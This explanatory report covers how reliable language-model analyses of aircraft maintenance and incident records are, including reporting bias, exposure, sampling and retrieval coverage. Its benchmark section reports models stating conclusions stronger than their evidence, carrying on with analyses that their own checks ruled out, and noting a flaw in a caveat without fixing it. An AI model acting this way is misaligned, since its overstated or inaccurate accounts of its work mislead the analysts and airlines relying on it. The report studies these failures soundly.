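# Reliability of language-model analyses of aircraft maintenance and incident records

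## Aircraft maintenance records and the claims language models draw from them

Mechanics, pilots, airlines and repair stations write aircraft maintenance and incident records when something on an aircraft fails, wears out or behaves oddly. Each record describes a defect, repair, incident or accident, usually in one to a few sentences of free text, with some coded fields such as a date or an aircraft type. Engineers have long counted the codes, but somebody had to read the free text for it to be of much use. Language models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and answer written questions in writing, now let an analyst ask what thousands of records show together. The answer is a dataset-wide claim, which is a statement about the whole set of records, such as which fault is most common or whether it is rising.

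People want language models to analyze these records mainly because there are so many of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects software to find themes in millions of safety reports and maintenance logs that human analysts cannot find at that scale. The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes Ask ASIP, a language-model assistant that helps FAA analysts query safety data in plain language, but gives no figures on how often the assistant's answers are right.

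The free text also contains information that the codes miss. In *Application of Natural Language Processing for Aircraft Defect Tracking in Maintenance Operations*, Scott, Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran software over some 120,000 pilot and maintenance reports and found six that together suggested a recurring hydraulic fault on one aircraft over about forty days. Four carried the code for hydraulic power and two the code for flight controls, so an engineer who counted by code, the usual method, would have seen two smaller problems. It is less certain that the two flight-control entries belong to the same fault. Most of the processing took under half an hour on a laptop. The software relied on word lists and word similarities, and it rated one report high-risk because of the word "change", which in that entry meant a power change, not a change of part. A language model uses the surrounding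 words and should usually distinguish the two meanings, which is much of the reason to use one.

An airline could use the results to shorten or lengthen an inspection interval, to check every aircraft of a type once, or to replace a part before it fails. A wrong result can waste that effort, or lead the airline to work on the wrong part while the real fault remains.

### Kinds of record

The simplest kind of record is the logbook entry. *MaintNet* (Akhbardeh, Desell and Zampieri, 2020) provides 6,169 of them from the University of North Dakota's aviation programme, each with one field for the problem and one for the action taken. An entry from July 2012 gives the problem as "#3 FWD PUSH ROD TUBE GSK LEAKING @ EGNINE". FWD means forward, GSK means gasket and EGNINE is a misspelling of engine. The leaking gasket belonged to the tube around a push rod, which works one of the engine's valves.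 The mechanic "REMOVED & REPLACED" the seals and started a leak check, where the printed entry breaks off. Another problem field reads "CAP SCREWE MISSING, L/H ENG #4 BAFLE", meaning that a screw is missing from the left-hand engine's number 4 baffle, a metal sheet that steers cooling air. The paper's four sample entries spell "baffle" four ways (BAFFLE, BAFLE, BAFL, BAF), and a search for the correct spelling finds only one of the three entries about baffles.

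Most logbook data also lack any category for the type of issue, as Akhbardeh, Desell and Zampieri (2020) note in *NLP Tools for Predictive Maintenance Records in MaintNet*, so a person or a program has to sort the entries before anyone can count them. Repeats complicate the count. In *Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs*, Kumar, Farahat and Gupta found 5,122 distinct problem-and-action pairs among the 6,169 entries, so about one entry in six repeats the wording of another. An analyst needs the dates and work-order numbers to tell whether a repeat records a second fault or is a second copy of the first entry.

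The FAA's Accident and Incident Data cover events in flight operations. To build the OMIn dataset, Mealey, Karr and colleagues (*Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence*, 2025) downloaded more than 210,000 of these records, from 1975 to 2022, and kept the 2,748 that had both a narrative and a maintenance-related code. One sentence reads "While taxiing lost nosewheel steering and brakes". Another record mentions a latched cargo door and ends mid-word: "Runway conditions at Steven's Village was extrem". These texts describe what pilots and ground crew noticed, not what a mechanic did about it afterwards.

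NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential, voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers. Staff remove identifying details, and expert analysts add codes. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. Analysts also shape the published records. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) describes how they merge several reports of one event into a single record, choose which reports receive detailed analysis and edit the narratives.

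The FAA's rule *Service difficulty reports* requires US airlines to report fires in flight, several kinds of engine shutdown, cracks and corrosion beyond the permitted limits, and other listed failures. They must also report any other defect that they believe has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. Airlines have 96 hours after the end of each reporting day to submit a report, which must identify the part, the action taken and the "apparent cause", such as wear, a crack, a design deficiency or personnel error. They enter this cause within days of the event, so it is an early judgement, and the rule therefore requires a supplement when more information arrives. The search on the website of the FAA's *Service Difficulty Reporting System* covers both these mandatory reports and the voluntary ones from general aviation (private and other non-airline flying), so a careless query mixes the two.

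Text length varies more than twentyfold between these sources. The table's Accident and Incident figure comes from the set that Mealey and colleagues selected, and the other three come from a random sample that Scott and colleagues measured.

| Records | Reporting | Mean length of text | Typical coded fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaintNet logbook entries | routine log | 11 words | aircraft system, dates, work order |
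| FAA Accident and Incident Data | official file of events | 17 words | aircraft type, type of event |
| ASRS reports | voluntary | 254 words | analyst's codes, including the primary problem |
| Service Difficulty Reports | mandatory for airlines | 33 words | aircraft, stage of flight, part, apparent cause |

A single fault can lead to several written records. Ihshaish and colleagues give the example of a cockpit display sent back to the workshop. The customer writes that it "blanks intermittently in flight", the technician traces the fault to the processor assembly, and the repair entry records that the assembly was replaced. An analyst who treats each text as a separate event would count this fault three times. The researchers also trained programs to identify the replaced part from just one of the three texts, and the score ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 (1 is perfect) depending on which text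 the program had.

### How a model receives the records

The most direct method is to paste all the records into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The whole MaintNet aviation log is 76,866 tokens, which a current large model can hold. The roughly 89,000 ASRS narratives that Ihshaish and colleagues worked with have a median length of 178 tokens, so together they total about 16 million, well beyond what most models accept. Even when all the records fit, the model composes its answer directly from the text, so a figure such as "43 leaks" is an estimate unless the model also runs a program to do the counting.

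Retrieval gets around the limit by selecting the records that seem most relevant to the question and giving only those to the model. Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025), in *KEO*, set out the usual procedure. Software turns the question and each piece of text into lists of numbers, *q* and *c*, that stand for their meaning, and scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

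The model then receives the few highest-scoring pieces. This works well when a mechanic asks whether anyone has seen a particular leak before. It works much less well for the question "which fault is most common?", because 20 of MaintNet's 6,169 entries are only 0.3 per cent of the total, and software chose those 20 because they resembled the question.

A knowledge graph is a network of things (parts, faults, events) joined by labelled links that software extracts from the text. Each link can carry a weight, the number of times it occurs in the records. In an example from Ai and colleagues, "engine quit" has a link of weight 21 to frozen fuel-tank sumps and one of weight 8 to water in the fuel system. To help answer a question, the software finds the matching points in the network, follows their links outwards and gives the model the heaviest ones as text. This preserves some information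 about frequency, but the weights depend on the extraction. If the software stores "engine quit" and "eng stopped" as two different things, it splits the weight between them.

The fourth method is slower but easier to check. A program sends the model one record at a time, the model assigns each a label (a category, such as the failure mode), and the program counts the labels. *LogSyn* (2025) describes a system that codes the MaintNet log this way, giving each entry a short summary and a fault category. An analyst can check any record's label and can measure the errors on a reference sample (records chosen at random and labelled by experts).

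Those errors are measured by sensitivity, the share of records truly in a category that the model labels as such, and specificity, the share of records outside the category that it correctly leaves out. If 100 of 1,000 records concern leaks, a model with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly adds 18 of the other 900. The resulting count of 108 leaks is close to the true 100, even though the model mislabelled 28 records.

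### Patterns, causes and recommendations

Suppose mechanics at an airline keep finding fluid under the hydraulic pumps of its regional aircraft. A model's summary of two years of records might read: "Leaks at the pump's shaft seal rose from 40 in the first year to 60 in the second. Heat in the engine bay hardens the seal. The airline should replace it every 1,500 flight hours." The first sentence is a dataset-wide pattern, the second a claim about cause, and the third a maintenance recommendation. All three are worded with equal confidence, but a reader can check the first against the records, while the second requires evidence about the seals themselves. The recommendation requires still more evidence, because it also assumes that a new seal would stop the leaks and that 1,500 hours is the right replacement interval.

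People often ask for patterns and recommendations in the same question. One test question in the study by Ai and colleagues asks which failure modes and seasonal trends recur across aircraft types and how they might inform maintenance scheduling. A good answer therefore has to describe the patterns and make recommendations based on them within a paragraph.

A pattern is easy to mistake for a cause when the records have a field for causes. "Forty of the 60 reports give wear as the apparent cause" describes a dataset-wide pattern in what people entered in a form, while "Wear causes the leaks" is a claim about pumps. Recommendations are prone to a similar mistake, because a log shows what mechanics did but seldom whether it was the best thing to do. Kumar and colleagues found 3,595 distinct problem descriptions in MaintNet, 736 of which had between 2 and 19 different recorded actions.

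### Three gaps between a claim and the aircraft

The claim may not match the records. If a careful count of the imaginary airline's entries gives 50 leaks in each year, the rise from 40 to 60 is a hallucinated trend, a pattern that the model reports but the records do not contain. Checking the records exposes the error whether the model invented the figures, received more entries from the second year than from the first, or mislabeled some of them.

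Maintenance records may not reflect the condition of the fleet. Suppose a count confirms that leak entries rose from 40 in the first year to 60 in the second, but the airline had told its mechanics at the start of the second year to log every trace of fluid instead of only drips. The rise is then a recording artefact, meaning a pattern in the records that comes from how people reported or labelled events, not from the aircraft. Rereading the entries would not reveal this, because each one is genuine. A model judge, a second language model that scores the first one's answers, would not reveal it either if it had only the same records. Real reporting systems do change in this way. The FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024), an order to its own staff, describes the management of its mandatory defect reports as "very inconsistent" after a reorganisation, but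 does not estimate the effect on the data.

A count can mislead about the fleet even when reporting stays the same. To compare two years, an analyst also needs the exposure, meaning the flight hours, flights or aircraft over which events could have occurred. If the airline recorded 40 pump leaks in 20,000 flight hours in the first year and 60 in 30,000 hours in the second, the rate was 2 per 1,000 hours in both years.

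Lastly, a real pattern may not have the cause the model gives. Suppose leaks per flight hour did rise and the second summer was hot, so the records seem to support the model's explanation. Suppose also that a new contractor began overhauling the pumps that year and left some shafts slightly misaligned. A misaligned shaft wears out a new seal as fast as the last, so an airline that followed the model's recommendation would pay for new seals every 1,500 hours and still have leaks.

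## Deciding whether the records can answer the question

Before running a model, an analyst should ask whether an error-free reading of every record would answer the question. If it would not, a better model will not help. Even a perfect reader of the imaginary airline's log could not tell whether its pumps had become worse, because the log omits the hours flown and the new instruction to the mechanics.

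How much the records must contain depends on the question. One detailed and credible entry can show that a pump on this type of aircraft has leaked in flight, but entries alone cannot show how often that happens, however many there are.

### What voluntary reports can show

According to the FAA's background page on ASRS, reports are unverified unless they lead to a safety alert. Even honest reporters make mistakes. For example, senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. Many events go unreported because people have not heard of ASRS, have little motive to write, or think the event too minor. For these reasons, the FAA advises that the information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". This advice applies to two of the most natural questions to ask a language model, "Which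 problem is most common?" and "Is it getting worse?" However, the FAA says the reports may be "very effective" for identifying hazards, accident precursors and issues that deserve further analysis.

NASA attaches a similar caveat to the sets of reports it publishes, such as its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026). It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude, but cannot tell whether that is over half of all such events or a small fraction. Near misses may seem more common in one area only because pilots there know ASRS better. A count does give a minimum, provided the reports are accurate and describe different events. In NASA's hypothetical example, 881 reports of aircraft off their track mean that at least 881 such events occurred.

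The public Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database contains less than 20 per cent of the submitted reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Staff forward reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board instead of processing them, so the database lacks the events an analyst would need when asking a model which faults most often end in an accident. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), a study that used a language model to propose hazards from ASRS, adds that the reports favour hazards that people noticed and survived.

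NASA considers the narratives the real strength of ASRS because the people involved explain what happened and why. Language models are also most useful here, because they can search tens of thousands of narratives for the few that describe the same unfamiliar hazard. This search does not require knowing how often the hazard occurs.

### Who writes a record, and why

Pilots and mechanics write to ASRS after an event they think compromised safety. The FAA offers them limited immunity from penalties if they report within ten days, so someone who broke a rule has a stronger motive to write than someone who found a worn seal. William Reynard, then director of ASRS, counted human error in more than 70 per cent of some 297,000 reports. A model could repeat that figure correctly and still mislead its reader, because the figure depends on who writes to ASRS as well as on what goes wrong. In *The Acquisition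 and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard also argued that volunteers write better accounts than people who are required to fill in a form. People in the second group, he said, may give superficial accounts because they are unsure how others will use them.

A rule requires airlines to send the FAA service difficulty reports on listed failures within days. The share of events reported should be high and fairly steady for clear events such as engine shutdowns. It is less predictable for unlisted defects, because each airline has to judge whether a defect endangered the aircraft. The rule also did not specify when airlines should report defects found on aircraft already out of service for long maintenance, so the FAA had to issue guidance, as ARSA's *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports* (2012) explains. A cluster of reports in one month may therefore reflect the maintenance calendar.

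Mechanics write logbook entries and work orders when they do the work. US federal regulations require anyone who acts on a failure critical to flight safety to record the action in the aircraft's log. These records should cover repairs more completely than voluntary reports do, but the number of defects they include depends on how often and how carefully mechanics inspect the aircraft. If an airline starts to inspect a duct twice as often, its mechanics will at first record more cracks, even if cracks are forming at the same rate.

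### Exposure and reporting in numbers

The number of reports depends on how much the aircraft flew, how often the event happened and how often somebody reported it:

reports = exposure × event rate × share reported

A model that receives only fault reports cannot determine which fleet has the higher fault rate, because that also depends on flight hours. In a hypothetical example, fleet A has 40 reports of a fault in 20,000 flight hours, and fleet B has 60 in 60,000. Fleet B has more reports, but its rate is 1 per 1,000 hours, compared with 2 for fleet A.

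Measuring exposure in flights instead of hours can reverse the result again. If A's flights last one hour and B's last three, each fleet has made 20,000 flights, and B has 3 reports per 1,000 flights compared with A's 2. Hours are the better unit for a pump that runs throughout the flight, and flights for landing gear that wears with each landing. An engineer should choose the unit based on how the part fails, before anyone sees which fleet looks better under each unit.

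In the second invented example, 100 events happen in each of two years and the amount of flying stays the same. People report 40 per cent of the events in the first year and 60 per cent in the second, perhaps after a campaign to encourage reporting. Reports rise by half, from 40 to 60, although the number of events has not changed. Neither a person nor a model can work out those percentages from the reports, because the reports contain nothing about the events that nobody reported.

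An analyst can still calculate how large a difference in reporting would account for a result. Fleet A's reported rate per hour is twice fleet B's, so the true rates would be equal if A's crews were twice as likely to report the fault, say 80 per cent of the time against 40. A difference that large is believable for a vague complaint such as an odd smell in the cabin, but much less so for engine shutdowns.

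Under-reporting also distorts a trend less if the share of events reported stays constant. If people report 40 per cent of events in each of two years and reports rise from 40 to 60, events have risen from 100 to 150, so both have risen by half. A committee of the US National Academies made this point about a NASA survey of pilots in *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, but warned that some biases may drift or change abruptly.

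Reporting habits change over time. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a 22-fold increase that far exceeds the growth in flying. Publicity also affects reporting. Reports of wrong runway use jumped in 2006 after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a statistical study by Gao and colleagues in which accidents in US commercial aviation helped to predict the later number of voluntary reports. A model that looks for emerging hazards in such data may instead find increases in reporting prompted by earlier accidents.

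A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret, because it can reflect either better safety or less reporting. Voluntary reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) from its members declined in the first half of 2025. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offered several explanations, including the season, better safety and lower participation. AIN (2025), a trade news outlet, suggested that lower participation could be the more likely explanation, because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation described the year's decline as an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, but promised to watch for "reporting fatigue".

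Drug regulators have a similar problem because they collect reports of side effects but not the number of patients who took each drug, as *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) explains. Analysts therefore often compare shares of reports, for example with the proportional reporting ratio. If the fault accounts for 40 of fleet A's 400 reports (10 per cent) and 60 of fleet B's 1,200 (5 per cent), the ratio is 2. It stays at 2 if A's crews report everything more readily, because the 40 and the 400 grow in proportion. But it rises when A has fewer faults of other kinds, so a high ratio is a reason to inspect the part but doesn't show how often it fails.

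### NASA's attempt to obtain rates

NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) in 1997 because existing databases, including ASRS, could not yield reliable rates. Instead of relying on voluntary reports, interviewers telephoned a random sample of airline pilots. They asked each pilot how many hours and flight legs (single flights from take-off to landing) they had recently flown, and how many times each event on a long list had happened. The team planned to calculate rates per hour for events that can happen at any time in flight, and per leg for those that happen mainly around airports. By the end of 2004, the team had completed more than 25,000 interviews.

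Many of the answers were implausible. The National Academies committee found that 161 pilots had reported 541 landings without clearance at airports with a working control tower. One pilot, who had flown fewer than 14 legs in the period, accounted for 303 of them, more than half the total. Eleven pilots supplied 338 of the 350 reports of going off the edge of a runway. Some exposure figures were also implausible, with pilots reporting 300 to 650 legs in 60 days. The committee could not tell whether the pilots or the people who typed in the answers had made the errors, but it said simple checks during the interviews would have caught many of them.

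The survey's questions also caused problems, according to the National Academies' *Analysis of NAOMS Questionnaires*. Interviewers asked about "commercial" flying without recording which type of aircraft or operation each event involved. Between 1989 and 2008, charter and air-taxi flying had over 33 times the fatal accident rate of the scheduled airlines. Its flight hours fell by a quarter over the same period, while the airlines' hours grew by 77 per cent. If the events in the survey followed a similar pattern, the overall event rate could have fallen without either kind of flying becoming safer.

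The NAOMS team also asked pilots to report engine failures, but a sound engine shut down by a faulty control unit can look the same from the cockpit. The team compared its figures with the FAA's and inferred that the FAA was missing failures. The committee considered the comparison misleading because the pilots were using a broader definition of engine failure than the FAA. It is easy to make the same mistake when using a model to compare ASRS narratives with mechanics' findings.

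GAO judged the project more favorably. It found that the planning and design followed accepted survey principles, called NAOMS "a successful proof of concept" and thought a new survey could overcome its limitations. GAO was mainly assessing the method, while the National Academies committee examined the released answers and advised against using them for system-wide trends. GAO also noted that nobody had established the accuracy of the rates, so the two bodies disagree less than their overall judgments suggest.

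Much of what went wrong with NAOMS was avoidable, so it is weak evidence that good rates cannot be obtained. An airline today can also take each aircraft's flight hours from its own operating records instead of relying on pilots' memories. It still has to check the event counts, because using the correct number of flights does not fix errors such as the 303 impossible landings.

### Matching the question to the data

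| Question | What the data must provide | What voluntary reports alone allow |
|---|---|---|
| Does this hazard exist? | One credible, detailed account, preferably with physical confirmation | Often a yes, but an absence of reports is not a no |
| How often does it occur? | All the events or a known share of them, and exposure in a suitable unit | A minimum count |
| Which fault is most common? | A similar share reported for every fault | A ranking of what people report |
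| Is it rising? | Exposure for each period, with steady reporting, inspection and labelling | A reason to check other data |
| Is fleet A worse than fleet B? | Exposure for both fleets, similar reporting and inspection, and allowance for other differences such as age | A difference in what people report |

If an analyst has only what is in the right-hand column, it is usually better to change the question than to add a warning to the answer. For example, an analyst can't tell from ASRS alone whether fumes in the cabin are becoming more common. The analyst could instead ask what kinds of fume event crews describe and which of them the airline's procedures don't cover, which ASRS can help answer and the airline can act on.

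### Whether a model will point out the problem

A written answer can compare two fleets without revealing that the records lack flight hours, whereas a spreadsheet calculation of a rate would stop at the empty column. For example, "Fleet B has the more serious problem, with 60 reports against fleet A's 40" reads as complete, and both numbers match the records, but no record supports the words "more serious".

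Models often go beyond their evidence in this way. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the conclusions that seven systems drew from documents they had found and cited. Another language model scored how far each conclusion exceeded the evidence. On every set of questions, at least 22 per cent of each system's conclusions were materially too strong. The figure was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research.

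The closest test of whether models account for how records were produced comes from other fields. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk from past cases in which earlier decisions had changed the outcomes. For example, a child who received help may look low-risk in the records because the help worked. Similarly, if an airline replaces a pump at the first sign of wear, its records will contain few failures of that pump, and a careless analysis will recommend replacing it later.

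Without a hint, the five newest models allowed for the effect of the decisions on the outcomes in 23 per cent of the child-welfare programs, 2 per cent of the healthcare ones and 78 per cent of the employment ones. In another 57 per cent of the child-welfare answers, the model mentioned the problem in its explanation but did not correct it in the program. A caveat in the text is therefore poor evidence that the analysis accounts for the problem. When given a simple description of how the decisions affected the outcomes, these models nearly always allowed for it.

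A model may find that the data cannot support an analysis and still carry it out. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 current models on industrial data that they had to analyse in stages. At some points a failed check, such as one showing that a gauge was too imprecise, should have ruled out the next step. The models continued in 92 per cent of the cases where they should have, but stopped in only 19 per cent of the cases where they should have stopped. In 174 cases a model correctly calculated the result that ruled out the next step, then took the step anyway. This scoring is strict, because it counts a forbidden calculation even if the final report leaves it out. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47 per cent of the points where the model should have stopped, with an interval from 31 to 61 per cent.

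Peng and colleagues also told the models that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task. GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but its rate of correct decisions to continue fell from 82 to 67 per cent. The other 12 models still stopped correctly less than half the time. Tests on other kinds of task found similar failures. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 earlier models often answered unanswerable questions. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), the best of nine models carried on with 23.5 per cent of the tasks for which it lacked the necessary tools.

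None of these experiments used aircraft records, so the percentages may not carry over, but the results are a good reason not to rely on the model to point out when the records cannot answer a question. The prompt should explain who wrote the records and why, supply the exposure data or say that they are missing, and state that "the records cannot show this" is an acceptable answer. Trying the same prompt on a question the records can answer is a useful check on whether the prompt makes the model refuse too readily.

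The analyst should also settle the question, the unit of exposure and the assumptions about reporting before asking the model for suggestions. In an experiment cited by Zhang and Coston, Herdağdelen and colleagues gave expert analysts' AI agents random preferences about matters such as what to measure and what to compare. The analysts followed the agent in 86 per cent of the choices.

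## Choosing which records the model reads

A model may never read most of an archive. An analyst filters the records by date or type and perhaps takes a sample to save time, and then software picks a few records for each question. Each step can be reasonable, but the model's answer is based only on the records that are left, even if it is worded as a claim about the whole archive.

### From 210,000 records to 100

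Mealey and colleagues built the OMIn dataset from the FAA's archive of more than 210,000 accident and incident records. The FAA sorts these records into 116 types, and the researchers judged that 8 of them concerned maintenance. They kept only records of those 8 types that included a narrative, which left 2,748 records, or about 1.3 per cent of the archive.

OMIn was built to test software on short, jargon-filled texts, and it suits that purpose. It is a weaker basis for estimating how often parts fail, because the filter drops any maintenance fault that the FAA filed under one of the other 108 types. For example, if a worn brake sent an aircraft off the runway, the record might carry a code for leaving the runway. An analyst could estimate how many such faults the filter missed by reading a few hundred records chosen at random from the 207,000 discarded. Dropping records without a narrative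 could also distort trends if staff left that field blank more often in some decades than in others.

Ai and colleagues then built knowledge graphs from random samples of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 OMIn records. They stopped at 500 so that the list of items already in the graph would still fit in the model's context window as it added more. The records themselves would all fit in a current model's context window, since the 2,748 of them come to about 47,000 words. Five hundred records are 18 per cent of OMIn and about 0.24 per cent of the FAA archive. A sample that size may be enough to compare ways of answering questions, which was their aim, but an airline that used the same method to look for rare faults would miss many of them.

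### What a random sample misses

A random sample gives every record the same chance of selection, so an analyst can calculate what it will probably miss. Suppose a fault appears in *K* of *N* records and the model reads *n* of them. The chance that it reads none of the *K* is a product of *K* fractions:

P(miss) = (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *K* + 1)/(*N* − *K* + 1)

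The first fraction is the chance that the sample leaves out the first of the fault's records. The second is the chance that it also leaves out the next one, and so on. For a fault in 5 of OMIn's 2,748 records and a sample of 500, the fractions run from 2,248/2,748 to 2,244/2,744. All five are close to 0.818, and multiplying them gives a chance of about 37 per cent that the sample misses the fault. With a sample of 100, the fractions are about 0.964 and the chance of a miss is 83 per cent.

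If twenty different faults each appeared in five records, a sample of 500 records would miss about seven of the faults on average. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given fault, the analyst would need to sample about 1,240 records, or 45 per cent of the set, and it is usually simpler to read the whole set.

The same formula can estimate how many cases the full set might contain when the sample contains none. Suppose the model finds no cracked brackets in a sample of 500. The analyst raises *K* until the chance of missing every case falls below 5 per cent, the usual convention. If the full set held 14 such records, the sample would miss them all 6.0 per cent of the time; with 15, the figure is 4.9 per cent. Finding none in 500 therefore allows for about 15 in the full set, and finding none in 100 allows for about 80. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation, which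 for 500 is 0.6 per cent, or 16 to 17 records. This is slightly too high here because it ignores the sample's share of the full set. All these figures assume that the model recognises the fault whenever it reads about it.

Small samples do much better with common faults. For a fault with a true share *p*, about 95 per cent of random samples give a share within this margin:

margin = 1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ]

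If 20 per cent of OMIn's records concerned fuel systems, the margin of error would be 3.2 percentage points for a sample of 500 and 7.7 for a sample of 100. Even the smaller sample would be enough to distinguish a fault found in 20 per cent of records from one found in 2 per cent.

A random sample can easily miss links between records. A sample of 500 records from OMIn has an 18 per cent chance of including any given record, but only a 3.3 per cent chance of including both records in a given pair. An analyst looking for a fault that recurs on one aircraft should therefore sample by aircraft and include every record for each one selected, rather than sample individual records.

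### How retrieval selects records

Retrieval software first splits the records into pieces of text. It usually keeps a logbook entry whole but may split a long ASRS narrative into several pieces. It then ranks the pieces by their similarity to the question and gives the language model only the top *k*, often between 5 and 50.

Splitting a record into pieces can itself cause errors. If a narrative names the aircraft type in its first piece and the cracked duct in its third, the model may receive the crack without the type, or count one event twice. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists such splitting among the main reasons retrieval fails on questions about a whole collection.

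The ranking causes a bigger problem, because the top *k* records are not a random sample. Suppose 300 of OMIn's records, or 11 per cent, concerned leaks, and an analyst asked what share did. The software looks for records that resemble the question, so 18 of the top 20 might concern leaks, and the model could report 90 per cent. The analyst cannot calculate a margin of error for this figure or correct it by weighting, because the records were selected by their wording and not with known probabilities. Repeating the search returns the same 20 records, so the analyst may get a similar answer and wrongly trust it.

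The value of *k* also limits any count. If there are 300 leak records and *k* is 50, the model receives at most 17 per cent of them. A question that names no fault, such as "Which fault is most common?", gives the software even less to match against the records, because an entry such as "fuel line chafed" contains none of the question's words.

Luo and colleagues tested such questions on more than 2,000 résumés, asking systems to count people who met certain conditions, find the highest or lowest value, or rank the results. The best existing retrieval method scored 1.51 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how complete an answer is with how much of it is correct. Their own method retrieves whole documents, uses a model to filter out irrelevant ones and uses a program for the arithmetic. It scored 6.63, which is still far too low to use. A stronger language model than the small one they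 used would probably do better, but it still could not count documents it was not given.

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared retrieval with full reading, using financial reports, property data and university statistics. With sets of up to 128,000 tokens, the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.2 per cent of questions correctly when it read everything and 55.9 per cent when it used retrieval. MaintNet's aviation log would fit within 128,000 tokens. Both methods were less accurate with sets of up to a million tokens, scoring 50.7 and 17.4 per cent, but retrieval lost a larger share of its score. In some of the largest sets, retrieval returned fewer pieces of text than there were documents, which made a correct answer impossible.

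### A benchmark for finding every record

*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGGBench, a benchmark for questions that require finding every relevant passage, whereas a few good passages are enough in most retrieval tests. It uses 45 research papers and 362 questions, such as "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?" Of these questions, 262 combine two or three conditions with "and" or "or". A language model checked each question against each passage, and people then changed about a tenth of its labels. They reviewed only the passages the model had not ruled out, so the answer key omits any that it ruled out wrongly.

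The researchers then added unrelated documents and removed some questions that had become too general. The number of passages rose from 4,755 to 16,294, and the share that held relevant evidence fell from 6.2 to 1.1 per cent. They measured the share of the relevant passages each system found, and the error in its count as a percentage of the true number. These are some of the results with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

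| Method | Evidence found, small set | Evidence found, large set | Mean count error, small set | Mean count error, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no documents | 0% | 0% | 108% | 177% |
| Plain retrieval | 4.2% | 0.8% | 46% | 53% |
| HippoRAG (retrieval with a graph) | 4.1% | 9.2% | 50% | 46% |
| ReAct (an agent that searches repeatedly) | 5.4% | 3.0% | 77% | 81% |
| DFA (the coverage-first method) | 62.3% | 21.1% | 54% | 86% |

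Zhu and colleagues explain the low scores using the example question "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" Plain retrieval ranked one relevant passage too low because its wording was unlike the question's. A method that searches in several rounds stopped after finding only part of the evidence. HippoRAG failed because its graph did not represent the concept of a legal domain. Raising *k*, the number of passages kept, from 5 to 50 helped plain retrieval little. The share of the evidence it found in the small set rose from 4 to 7 per cent, but the mean count error rose from 46 to 186 per cent because most of the extra passages were irrelevant.

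Their own method, DFA, first settles what the question means. For instance, "How many repeated leaks were there recently?" could refer to aircraft or to entries in an airline's log, and to a month or a year. DFA then filters the passages, for example with words such as "legal" and "law", and inspects both those it kept and those it discarded. If the filter was too strict, it tries a looser one. Finally, a model checks the remaining passages in batches and merges duplicates. When DFA did not inspect the discarded passages, the share of the evidence it found in the small set fell from 63 to 55 per cent.

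DFA improves coverage much more than counting. In the large set it found over twenty times as much evidence as plain retrieval, but its counts were less accurate. More than half of the questions had five or fewer matching items, so a system that retrieves almost nothing and reports a small number will often be close. An accurate total is therefore poor evidence that a system has found the right records, and an analyst should ask for the record numbers behind it. Even with the newer model Gemini 3 Flash, DFA found only 49 per cent of the evidence in the large set.

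A logbook entry should be easier to judge than a research paper because it is short and usually concerns one fault. Keyword filtering is harder, though, because a mechanic may spell a word like "baffle" four different ways.

### Graphs and community summaries

Another approach is to condense the whole set before anyone asks a question. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, GraphRAG. A model reads the text in 600-token pieces, lists the things each piece mentions, and briefly describes them and how they are related. Software merges things with identical names into single points of a weighted knowledge graph. An algorithm then divides the graph into groups of closely linked points, called communities, and divides those into smaller ones. In an airline's records, pumps, seals and hydraulic leaks might form one community.

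The model writes a summary of each community. To answer a question, it drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and rates the draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100. Software removes the drafts rated 0 and passes the rest back to the model, highest-rated first, up to a length limit. The model then writes the final answer from them.

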